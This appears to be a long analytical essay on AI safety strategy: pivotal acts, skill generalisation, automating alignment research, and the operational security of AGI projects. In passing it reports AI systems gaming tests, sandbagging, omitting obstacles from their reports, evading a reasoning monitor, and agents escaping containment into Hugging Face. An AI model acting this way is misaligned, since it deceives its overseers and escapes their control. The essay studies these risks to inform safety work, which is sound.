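### What training on one task does for the others

The 2026 review argues that the claim about red cars "just turned out to be wrong", at least where it matters. AI companies spend billions of dollars on sets of practice tasks for particular skills. When a company spends more on tasks for software development, its models improve at that much faster than at everything else. If skills spread so easily, the review argues, companies could instead train their models on mathematics, for which practice problems are cheap, and wait for them to become good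 at law and programming.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He said Yudkowsky's claim that learning one skill brings others applied only to skills valuable enough to help prevent a catastrophe. A chess program plainly doesn't learn anything else. Habryka thought that special training can push a model slightly ahead in one field, but that nobody knows how to push it far ahead without improving it at nearly everything. He said that models that become good software engineers also become good lawyers, and that a model trained only on mathematics would overfit, learning the peculiarities of its practice problems and no longer improving even at mathematics. He also pointed out that people worried about AI would rather it weren't good at software development, because AI companies use that skill to build stronger AI.

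Another commenter, who sided with the reviewer, had thought there was some chance that the training behind o1 and o3, OpenAI's early reasoning models, would generalise to everything, and expected AGI slightly later after seeing how little it did. A third commenter quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects such training to generalise more as companies train models on more kinds of tasks. He compares this with early language models, which began to generalise only when OpenAI trained them on text from all over the internet. One of them could roughly estimate the next price in a list of house sizes and prices, although nobody had taught it to.

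The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Habryka agreed that a company that wants better mathematics now should train its models on more mathematics problems. He thought training explains most of the differences between models of the same generation, while each new generation is better than the last at many things at once. If he is right, developers can make a model's skills somewhat uneven, but they would have to make them extremely uneven to get a world-saving skill without any of the dangerous ones.

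The reviewer suggested that the matter would be much closer to settled if people knew how much of the improvement from training an AI on programming is in programming and how much is in everything else. AI companies have presumably measured this, but nobody in the discussion could give a number.

### Training for a job that nobody can rehearse

Yudkowsky also argues that a limited AI couldn't learn a pivotal task by safe repetition. A program can learn Go by playing millions of games, but it can't safely fail a million times at building nanotechnology. It also wouldn't get a thousand tries at burning every GPU, because people would notice the first few. Ngo suggested training another narrow AI to produce the missing practice data. Yudkowsky answered that if there isn't enough data to train an AI for the task, there isn't enough to train an AI to imitate the data either.

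In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says this overlooks how people are likely to build such systems. He expects developers to train AIs on smaller tasks that give quick feedback, then combine these skills in large projects, at first with many people involved. No AI would have to go straight from practice problems to a finished nanofactory. The 2026 review counts this as a very good prediction, because companies now train their models on huge numbers of short tasks and scientists use these models as collaborators.

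Christiano's picture weakens Yudkowsky's argument about rehearsal more than his argument about danger. A project that combines thousands of safe skills could still produce something lethal, and the people working on the project might not understand all of it. They would at least have many chances to notice a problem along the way, though Christiano also expects more of the work to become automatic, which would reduce those chances.

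### Which ability comes first

For each task that might be pivotal, Ngo wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do it would be. He thought much of the argument about dangerous AI was wrongly focused on what a highly intelligent and highly agentic AI would do if asked to perform such a task. That AI would probably do terrible things when given almost any task, so we learn little about a particular task from how it would behave. If developers could get a pivotal task done by an AI that was still bad at pursuing goals in the world, they could do so before anyone built a more dangerous AI.

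Ngo thought science might be such a task, because evolution selected people for surviving and competing with one another, and hardly at all for doing science. People are therefore probably much closer to the limit of what a brain like theirs could do in politics than in physics. So an AI as good at science as Einstein should be easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Ngo also pointed out that humans took over the world without first solving the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution had directed their intelligence at other things. Training could similarly direct an AI's intelligence at science and leave it comparatively bad at gaining power.

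Someone objected to Ngo's example that people might have been slow to prove the Riemann hypothesis because few of them cared about it. A fairer test would compare a history in which humanity's main goal was to prove it with one in which the main goal was to take over the world. As with much of the evidence about human abilities, it's hard to separate what people can do from what they have bothered to do.

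Yudkowsky agreed that Ngo was, in a sense, literally right about Einstein. But he thought people who don't know what science and taking power have in common will always overestimate how far they can push one without getting the other. He was less worried about an AI that was about as intelligent as a below-average person and had trained only on subjects like mathematics. He said it would "probably" not destroy the world, stretching out the word "probably".

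Ngo's argument also depends on how an AI's skills compare with each other, but safety depends on how good the AI is at seizing power. An AI that is ten times better than people at science and only twice as good at seizing power is still better than people at seizing power. Ngo accepted that his reasoning stops being useful once an AI is good enough at everything, but he thought it might still apply to the first systems that could do something pivotal.

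He also described such a system, which developers might train on experiments that last a few hours or days, so that it never learns to remember a goal for longer. It could be excellent at finding patterns in data and still lose track of what it was doing within a month. Yudkowsky counted these limits among the sensible precautions for a pivotal act, though he didn't think that together they would make one safe. Such limits can also fail without warning. As he remembered it, developers had trained one language model to handle about 380 tokens at a time and found that it could handle about 4,000.

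Yudkowsky then asked, "But what is it we do with the intelligence thus weakened?" He made the same point by offering to build a very safe rock for anyone who could save the world with one. Each restriction makes an AI safer but also limits what it can do, so someone has to check that it can still perform a pivotal act. Ngo mainly suggested using such AIs for alignment research. He also expected them to create great wealth and scientific advances, in a world that would take AGI much more seriously. He admitted that his ideas about pivotal acts were not very specific.

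The question about the rock shows that someone has to fill in the X, though it doesn't answer Ngo's question. Filling it in with familiar examples gives mixed results. A treatment that makes people much smarter might come from an AI that is good at biology and little else. But if it only worked on embryos, the children would need about twenty years to grow up, and Yudkowsky expects humanity to have months or a few years. Molecular machines might work fast enough, but DeepMind's AlphaFold, a narrow AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, does only a small part of the work of designing such machines. Yudkowsky said that AlphaFold lacks the necessary concepts and has no way to invent or use them.

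### Evidence from freelance work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best public measure of how unevenly AI's practical skills develop. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who had sold similar work online. The projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, video production and data analysis, and took the professionals an average of 28.9 hours each. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The index leaves out jobs that need physical labour or conversation with the client.

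In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the others had $50, partly because Fable 5 costs more to run. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Fable 5.1, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now.

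These scores bear mainly on the claim that abilities come in bundles, and at any one time they look like evidence against it. In mid-2026, the best model tested did about one project in six at least as well as the professional. The Center for AI Safety also found that models were no worse at projects that had taken people longer. The models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a video game by playing it in real time. How hard a job is for people is therefore a poor guide to whether AI can do it, and an AI that fails at something easy may still be able to do something dangerous.

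The change in scores over time looks like evidence for bundling. The best score rose about sixfold in less than eight months, across many largely unrelated kinds of work. Some of the rise may be due to better tools, since the models in the mid-2026 tests had a full desktop computer and a second AI to criticise their work. Companies may also have trained their models for some of these jobs. But it seems unlikely that they trained each skill separately and that all of them happened to improve so quickly.

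People who share Yudkowsky's view can accept that AI abilities are uneven. *The Problem*, an essay with a similar outlook, predicts that weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and that strong ones will fall well outside the human range. On that view, the gaps are typical of weak AI and will stop mattering as AI gets stronger. This may be right, but it also means that today's gaps can't be used as evidence against the theory.

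The index somewhat supports Christiano's view that AIs can combine skills they learned on short tasks. The researchers keep most of the projects private, so models can't have practised on them, and many have several parts. But going from these projects to a pivotal act is a very large step. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well-defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could automate a whole profession. Preventing every other group from building a dangerous AI is neither well-defined nor self-contained.

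The order in which these skills arrived is less encouraging for Ngo, because an uneven AI is safer only if it learns the useful skills before the dangerous ones. When Mythos Preview was carrying out network attacks that take professionals days, the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%, although nobody had published a score for Mythos Preview. Fable 5, which came later, still couldn't redesign an engagement ring well enough to satisfy a client.

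## AI that does alignment research, and help that comes without one decisive act

When AI safety researchers look for a job that AI could do before it becomes lethal, they often choose alignment research. According to *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, this is central to the plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and to separate plans by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. People call the approach bootstrapping because each AI would help align a more capable successor.

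Near the start of his September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested discussing the pivotal act "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". Yudkowsky answered that it would be more sensible to do "some other pivotal act first", so he seems to have accepted that this was one. But making faster progress on alignment could also be a capability, or just a contribution to a common pool, and how much of the plan is still missing depends on which it is.

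### An act, a capability or a contribution

Ngo's phrase describes a speed. An AI can work faster than people for years without finishing, and it can finish without anyone using the result. A complete plan needs at least these steps:

1. Developers build an AI that does alignment research better or faster than people.
2. They get it to do real research, and not something that only looks like research.
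3. The work solves enough of the problem before anyone builds a lethal AI.
4. Somebody uses the solution to build a powerful AI that does what they intend.
5. That AI, or the spread of the solution, keeps everyone else's unaligned AI from killing people.

A developer who completes the first two steps has a capability. Its results join everyone else's, and nothing decisive has to happen until the last step. Someone who calls the research itself a pivotal act may stop planning after the third step, when the most reckless group still hasn't read the solution.

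Automated research can still qualify as pivotal. Arbital counts uploading fifty researchers and running them at high speed as a pivotal act, so an AI that did the same work should count too. The research qualifies if it drastically raises the chance of a good outcome, which depends on the last two steps.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a 10% chance of solving alignment in time by themselves and an 80% chance with the AI's help, and that nobody survives without a solution. If a solution has a 90% chance of leading to survival, the AI raises the overall chance of survival from 9% to 72%. If a solution has only a 10% chance of leading to survival, because reckless groups ignore it, equally good research from the AI raises the overall chance from 1% to 8%.

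People who favour bootstrapping can fill the gap in two ways. They can use the aligned AI to carry out some other pivotal act, in which case the research is preparation and the plan has all the problems of that act. Or they can give the solution away and count on other developers to want it. Many probably would, since few people want to build an AI that kills them, but developers who think their AI is already safe may not.

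### Why Yudkowsky would do something else first

Yudkowsky thought that Ngo's proposal required "extreme levels of alignment". He thought humanity was unlikely to survive, but hoped that if it did, it could do so by running a superintelligence only to engineer nanosystems. He considered this lethally dangerous, but less dangerous than having it do alignment research. An AI that solved alignment would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, so it would know how to build a successor and how to mislead the people checking its work. An AI that designs molecular machines could in principle work without either skill.

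He expected the first usable alignment solution to be about 98% "don't think about all these topics", meaning topics close to dangerous inventions, and 2% thinking about one dangerous topic without coming up with a lethal strategy. Alignment research is a poor fit for this approach because the AI would have to think about minds, deception and AI design all day.

Ngo found these regimes less frightening because they involve solving intellectual problems rather than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world. He worried about a powerful mind thinking about a subject in which dangerous strategies become easy to find. Ngo still hoped that AIs could help solve alignment before they were intelligent enough to decide to take over.

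Yudkowsky's objection is stronger against an AI that solves the whole alignment problem by itself than against one that runs experiments people have designed, such as testing whether a monitor catches a small model when it lies. AI companies have started using AI to write code for AI systems, whether or not that is wise. Keeping these systems out of alignment research wouldn't undo that, and would probably leave more of them working on making AI more powerful.

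### Kosoy's range

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, defended bootstrapping in a comment on the conversation. She and Yudkowsky agreed that people can do productive work on alignment now, but that it isn't productive for them to attempt a pivotal act directly. Kosoy concluded that human ability is enough for some progress on alignment but not for a direct pivotal act. She argued that the same should be true of an AI slightly above the human level, so there must be some range of ability that allows superhuman alignment research but no direct pivotal act. She added that AI might cross this range too quickly for it to matter in practice.

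The argument shows that an AI in this range could make progress on alignment, but not that it could solve the problem. People have made progress against cancer for a century, and a slightly better oncologist wouldn't cure it next year. A developer might make up for this by running thousands of copies of the AI at high speed. That would help a great deal if alignment takes a huge amount of good work, but much less if it takes an idea that nobody at that level can have.

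Kosoy also pointed out that many ways of making an AI safer make it less effective. For example, developers can have it choose at random among its better plans instead of taking the best one, which may score so well only because of a terrible side effect. They can also have it act only when it is confident enough. So at a level of capability where an unrestricted AI could destroy the world, a carefully restricted one might still be unable to save it. Kosoy wasn't sure that bootstrapping would work, but thought the ability to do superhuman alignment research was a useful threshold, because researchers can use it to judge how capable an AI they must be able to align.

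She doubted that keeping an AI's thinking narrow, as Yudkowsky proposed, was the only way to align it at this threshold. An AI could imitate its users at a larger scale, though predicting people may be too hard if nobody knows which features matter. Or it could learn what its user wants and plan how to achieve it, but somebody would have to define "what the user wants" precisely.

A commenter who agreed with Kosoy thought that even a narrow, superhuman theorem prover might be worth the risk. Researchers tend to avoid ideas that depend on statements they expect to be hard to prove, and with a very strong prover they could explore those ideas. If so, Bob may have underestimated how much Arbital's proof oracle would help MIRI, because he assumed that researchers would keep asking the same questions.

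### Work that people can check

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) describes the kind of AI that bootstrapping would need. This "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) would safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. The concept adapts an idea from the researcher Jan Leike. The essay is part of Carlsmith's larger project, "AI for AI safety", which means using AI labour to make civilisation better at handling the alignment problem.

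Carlsmith argues that building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could build the superintelligence could build the MVP first and then finish with its help. People who couldn't build an aligned superintelligence by themselves might still manage the MVP. This is a good reason to prefer bootstrapping to doing all the work by hand. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because he compared alignment research with engineering nanosystems, which is a much narrower job than an aligned superintelligence would have.

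Carlsmith also expects that an AI able to take control from humanity could do top-level alignment research, since a rogue AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually. Somebody will therefore probably have an AI capable of this research before humanity loses control. But this only means that AI will be able to do the research no later than it can take control. Ngo hoped for a period in which AI could help but wasn't yet dangerous, and Carlsmith's argument would still hold if that period never came.

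The developers then have to get good research out of the system, which requires them to recognise it. Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. For example, someone can judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by checking its contents or by finding out who wrote it and how. People usually have good evidence that a human colleague was honestly trying. They have less evidence of this about an AI, so they have to rely more on checking the work.

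Even an AI with no hidden plans can fail here. It may cheat and still score well, for example by writing a program that bypasses the tests it should pass, or it may produce something that nobody knows how to judge. Carlsmith thinks this problem is much smaller for what he calls empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science. If an AI reports that a training method makes models lie less, other people can repeat the experiment. Conceptual research is harder to check, because for some questions about how a superintelligence would behave, people can do little more than think about the answer.

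He therefore proposes to automate the empirical part first. The automated researchers would do a huge amount of work on ways to evaluate AI, such as detecting deception and looking inside models, and people would use these methods to automate the conceptual part safely. The plan depends on being able to learn about stronger systems from experiments on weaker ones. An experiment can show that a monitor catches today's models when they cheat, but it can't directly show what a model will do once it could get away with seizing power.

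Yudkowsky had argued that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano replies that in almost every field it is much easier to verify a result than to produce one. This is true of most engineering, but it may be less true of alignment because, as Carlsmith notes, researchers already disagree about which work in the field is good.

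An AI that was secretly seeking power could make all this harder by sabotaging its research or by "sandbagging", deliberately doing worse than it can. Anthropic gave this as a reason to study both soon, because the models that can automate much of AI research would also take on "the first load-bearing autonomous alignment projects". An error in such a project could carry over into every later system that relied on it.

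Some people think the difficulty of these problems is a reason to reject the plan. Michael Dickens's *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* (2025) argues that companies that plan to bootstrap are admitting that they can't solve alignment and will rely on a technique nobody has used before. The complaint about novelty is fair, although Carlsmith points out that people take the same approach for granted in making AI more powerful, since hardly anyone expects humans to build a superintelligence without help from AI.

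### Whether alignment research speeds up more

Even excellent automated alignment research may come too late, because the same skills speed up the work that makes AI dangerous. Christiano expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also be able to greatly accelerate alignment research. He concedes that the problem remains, since AI makes both the danger and the solution arrive sooner.

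Suppose lethal AI is ten years away at the present pace and a solution to alignment is twenty years away. If AI makes both alignment research and other AI research five times faster, lethal AI arrives in two years and the solution in four. Lethal AI still comes first, and governments have two years to react instead of ten. For the solution to come first, AI has to speed up alignment research more than twice as much as it speeds up other AI research.

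There are reasons to expect the opposite. Developers can often judge research on AI capabilities by whether a score goes up, which makes it easier to automate than even the empirical part of alignment research. Alignment is also a young field with few experts and few examples of good work to train on. Carlsmith is most afraid of a feedback loop in which fast AI labour builds more capable AI while safety work is limited by slow, scarce human labour. He thinks this makes it extremely important to hold back on building more capable AI, but he worries about how hard a long worldwide pause would be to achieve.

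Companies could also choose to speed up the wrong research. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* questions whether they will use their AI labour for alignment or mostly to make stronger products. If a company uses an alignment MVP to improve the next model's test scores, the capability exists but isn't being used for the plan.

### How much research AI does in late 2026

The best available evidence is about AI research as a whole, of which alignment is only one part. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated AI research intern he had wanted, according to the newsletter Latent Space. An intern usually works on problems someone else has chosen and checks in with a supervisor.

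OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to the public that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes this from the company's system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks. The card also describes behavior that would make the model's research harder to trust and supervise. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning.

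METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Mowshowitz cites the estimate to dispute Anthropic's decision that its latest release, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed one of the company's thresholds for autonomy. The estimate was for a different internal model, but he considers the two reasonably close in ability. If capabilities research does go 1.9 times as fast, then in the example with ten and twenty years, alignment research would have to go 3.8 times as fast for the solution to arrive at the same time as the danger.

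Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that tests like METR's make AI look better than it is at real work. He cites data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier and AI can handle only much shorter tasks. Between June and October, the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability at OpenAI grew far more slowly than one would predict by extrapolating METR's results.

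Naam's claim and METR's estimate may both be right. If people break a project into short tasks and hand most of them to an AI, they can work nearly twice as fast even though the AI could never run the project itself. This kind of help would suit Carlsmith's empirical research, where people choose the experiments. It would help less with questions that nobody knows how to break up.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own research work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch held them to the standards it expects of human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, both averaging 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

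The group published new results on 17 November, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Graders marked the work by hand and gave Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose 17 points in less than a month, while OpenAI's did not change.

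Although the models averaged 82%, what they lacked matters a great deal in alignment research. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Laboratories that want AI to help judge research would have to correct for this preference, or the AI reviewers might approve mistakes made by AI researchers.

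These faults would do less harm in an experiment with a clear result than in an argument about superintelligence. So AI in late 2026 can probably speed up the easier part of alignment research, but it still falls short of Carlsmith's alignment MVP. That could change quickly if Anthropic's scores keep rising at the same rate.

### Lowering the risk without a single act

Christiano doesn't think anyone has to choose a pivotal act for this research to serve. In his reply to *AGI Ruin*, he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided" and describes three ways aligned AI could reduce the danger from unaligned AI, none of which has to be decisive by itself.

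Aligned AI can advance alignment research. It would start small, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. Developers would adopt what worked, so each new generation of AI would be less likely to turn against people and better at helping with the next one.

It can also demonstrate the danger convincingly. Under conditions that prevent any harm, researchers might use it to build a model that behaves well in tests but acts against its operators when it gets the chance. People who had dismissed the risk as science fiction could then watch it happen, and might support limits they would otherwise oppose.

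Christiano's last mechanism is using up "free energy", meaning the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. For example, an unaligned AI that escaped into a world full of insecure computers could take over millions of them and use them to make itself stronger. If aligned AIs had already found and repaired most of the security flaws, it could take over fewer. Aligned AIs might also be the first to use easy ways to make money, or simple improvements to AI software that nobody had yet noticed.

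All three mechanisms take time, and Christiano thinks there will be time because AI will improve itself gradually, much as human researchers improve it now. He doesn't expect a threshold at which an AI suddenly becomes smart enough to improve itself and far surpasses everyone else. If he is wrong, aligned AI might not repair much before the first lethal system appears.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, extends the approach from AI systems in general to particular tools. Some would help people predict developments. An AI forecaster with a strong record might warn a government about a new technology early enough to prepare, and rival governments that both trusted it would find it easier to agree on the facts. Other tools would help people cooperate. An automated negotiator could consider far more possible deals than diplomats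 have time for, and an AI inspector could check whether a country was keeping a treaty without revealing its secrets.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also include tools that deal with one danger directly, such as AI that automates safety research, AI that helps companies protect their models from theft, and AI that screens for people trying to make a new pandemic virus. They expect the most important tools to be more direct than better crops, which might also help if hunger makes war more likely and war makes a catastrophe more likely. Arbital makes much the same judgment about the paper on self-driving trucks.

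Market forces will probably produce most valuable tools soon after they become possible. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that deliberate effort could bring some tools forward by only weeks or months, but could bring less profitable or harder-to-imagine ones forward by years. Even a short gain could matter if it changed which of two abilities came first. A system that screens orders for dangerous DNA is much more useful if it arrives three months before AI can help an amateur design a virus than if it arrives three months after.

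To get a tool sooner, people can collect examples of good work for training, develop ways to score results, or build the software that lets a general model do the job. They can also persuade companies to set aside computing power for the tool and help the institutions that need it prepare to use it. Much of this requires nobody else's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous ability often requires wide agreement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the people working to reduce existential risk should focus on this work.

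They admit that better tools for cooperation can do harm. A clique could use them to take power and keep it. Tools that let people make unbreakable commitments could start a race to be the first to threaten everyone else, or tie humanity to decisions it makes before it knows enough.

### The last reckless builder

The obvious objection is that this help doesn't stop the last reckless AI developer, who can ignore free alignment research, disbelieve a demonstration and stay out of every treaty.

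In the earlier example of five groups with a 10% yearly risk each, the chance of surviving ten years was about half of one percent. Suppose that free alignment research lets four of them cut their yearly risk to 1%, while the fifth ignores it. The chance of survival rises to about 23%. Even if the four became perfectly safe, it would rise only to 35%, because the fifth group would still probably destroy the world by itself.

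But some diffuse help does reduce the risk from the fifth group. If better security kept it from stealing or copying a dangerous model for the first eight of the ten years, the chance of survival would rise from 23% to about 54%. If instead the other groups' AIs and the repairs they had made stopped three out of four of its disasters, the chance would be about 52%. With both, it would be about 64%, and most of the remaining risk would come from the four careful groups.

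Nobody in this example performs a decisive act, so Christiano could be right that survival doesn't require one. But the result depends heavily on whether defence works. Repairing software doesn't protect against an engineered plague, and if a lethal AI can always find an attack that nobody has prepared for, defenders may prevent almost no disasters. The chance of survival would then stay near 23%, or 54% with better security, and a longer period of danger would lower it further.

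In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Kosoy prefers to talk about an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI rather than a pivotal act, because nobody knows what form a realistic defense would take. It might be one dramatic intervention or thousands of ordinary precautions. In either case, she argues, solving the technical problem means designing an aligned AI capable enough to be useful in such a system.

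A diffuse plan therefore also needs a pivotal capability, or several abilities that together amount to one. Like people who propose a single act, its supporters have to estimate how strong the most dangerous AI will be and whether the defenders' AI will be strong enough to stop it. That question is easier to avoid when the help comes in small pieces, because each piece can be useful even if the whole defence is too weak.

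## What lies between having the capability and a successful act

An AI strong enough to stop every dangerous project doesn't prevent a catastrophe by itself. Its builders have to align it well enough for this one task, keep control of it, prevent anyone from stealing it, and decide to use it in time. The act then has to work, and its effect has to last.

The chances below are invented and only illustrate how the steps combine. Each one assumes that all the earlier steps have gone well.

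| Step | Chance, given the steps before | Chance of getting this far | Final result if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some group has an AI powerful enough for a pivotal act | 0.5 | 50% | 3.6% |
| The AI is aligned well enough for that act | 0.3 | 15% | 6% |
| Its holders keep control of it and decide to act in time | 0.4 | 6% | 4.5% |
| The act succeeds | 0.6 | 3.6% | 3% |
| The effect lasts | 0.5 | 1.8% | 3.6% |

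The chance that every step succeeds is 1.8%, and making the first step certain raises it only to 3.6%. The first row covers only power. Operators who can't direct their AI don't have a pivotal capability in the full sense, so the chance of having one here is closer to the 15% in the second row.

Failing at the second step can also do harm. In this example, there is a 35% chance that some group has a very powerful AI that it can't use safely. Making it certain that a group gets such an AI doubles that to 70%, while adding less than two percentage points to the chance of success. A group that gets there by skimping on safety may gain nothing. If rushing cuts the chance of alignment from 0.3 to 0.15, the chance of success falls back to 1.8%.

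### The least AI that will do the job

MIRI's 2017 outline works backwards from a good long-run future in eight steps. The sixth is a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned AGI with only the abilities it needs to end the acute risk period. The seventh concerns the project that builds it, and in the eighth, researchers steer the field towards kinds of AGI that people can understand and align.

*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* says that developers of a "minimal aligned" system should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and also give it as few abilities as they can. At least two readers had taken the phrase to mean "minimally aligned", as if developers should do as little safety work as possible and then deploy. Limiting the system's abilities doesn't justify doing less safety work, because a good plan should work, or at least fail safely, even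 if the system turns out much smarter than anyone intended.

One reader asked whether a team with an unsolved safety problem could run its AI below the scale where it expected trouble. The reply was that a team relying heavily on this for its first AGI is probably "in a really bad state". It is better to have a system that never looks for solutions to problems nobody wants solved than one that looks for them and fails because it lacks the hardware, since the second system could succeed if it got more hardware.

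MIRI also wanted developers to be able to explain the purpose of all of an AGI's important computation, and to reject any change that would leave them unable to do so. It expected that most kinds of AGI couldn't be aligned after the fact without delays of several years. A group only months ahead of its competitors can't wait that long, so it has to choose a design long before it has the capability.

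In September 2026, senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic did not claim to have solved alignment. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

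A minimal system should be easier to align than a superintelligence, so a pivotal act might still be possible even if Hubinger is right. But the AI companies' best models are general systems, close to the opposite of the minimal ones MIRI had in mind.

### Who holds it

MIRI called the project at the seventh step "operationally adequate". *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, by Yudkowsky, explains what this requires. He wrote it in November 2017 for a researcher who had asked what a good project would look like, and it came out in 2022. He grades each dimension on a scale that starts at "token".

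| Dimension | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in power opposes the very idea of aligning AGI | Everyone up to the board understands the danger, and the board accepts that technical leaders may have to erase the AI |
| Research closure | Staff can get away with not publishing a discovery | Everyone agrees on secrecy and sees only what they need |
| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | Major governments can't quietly steal the code without an unusual effort |
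| Commitment to the common good | Leaders don't openly look forward to being dictators | Leaders put not harming humanity ahead of their own good ideas |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that AI won't automatically obey them | Someone who can invent deep safety measures leads the technical work, with almost unlimited backing |
| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else |

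The security requirements are strict because Yudkowsky expected even a good project to go through at least one very dangerous year, in which it couldn't yet align its AGI well enough for even a minimal pivotal act, but anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world. He thought everyone would die if the code leaked to the public, and very probably also if several intelligence agencies got it, because at least one would misjudge the alignment problem and all of them would fear the others. Even leaked ideas might let somebody build a lethal AGI with a tenth of the labour.

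If someone steals an AI, its owner still has it but has much less time to use it.

According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), frontier AI research in the United States was vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. Developers can also lose control of their AI systems. Axios reports that in August 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

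Merging projects doesn't necessarily help. Yudkowsky points out that if a project with adequate secrecy merges with a leakier one, the combined project will still leak, even if one department is secretive. Good intentions among leaders don't necessarily help either, unless they come with a lot of dull work. *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* argues that an AI organisation must make this kind of adequacy one of its top three priorities, because it won't happen if it is only in the top seven.

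Yudkowsky's list is much easier to apply to locks and guards than to alignment mindset. He thought people without this mindset couldn't recognise it in others, and that getting it into a new project essentially meant trusting him or Soares. An outsider can't check their judgement. His verdicts on particular companies are also nine years old. The two-year lead is easy to compare with the present, when public models from rival companies are only months apart.

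### Daring to use it

Most of the criteria on this list for a trustworthy command structure concern its willingness to stop. For example, MIRI wanted technical leaders to be able to delete the code or abort the project without interference. A group can meet these criteria very well and still be unable to bring itself to carry out a pivotal act.

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd expects the first aligned AGIs to follow their owners' orders, so somebody would have to order the pivotal act. The owners may not dare, because stopping everyone else from building AGI is likely to be risky or bloody. In his scenario, if they do nothing, AGI spreads to more and more people until one of them decides to strike first, and humanity dies despite having solved alignment.

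OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident, so a company can act quickly on its own systems after an alarming incident. Acting on everyone else's systems is a much bigger decision, and the company might not be free to make it. Axios quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruling out even a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Hesitant leaders may hope that a smaller disaster will force their decision. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives several reasons not to rely on this. A warning shows people a problem without solving it. If developers respond by penalising an AI for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will catch, so the warnings may become rarer as the danger grows. Carlsmith compares this with climate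 change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

Soares was gloomier in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, where he called the coronavirus a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicted that the world would waste it. Carlsmith replied that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters, had changed how people treated nuclear power. He thought a rogue AI that killed 50 million people might lead to worldwide bans. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but expected that few AIs would be able to do so much harm without also being able to kill everyone.

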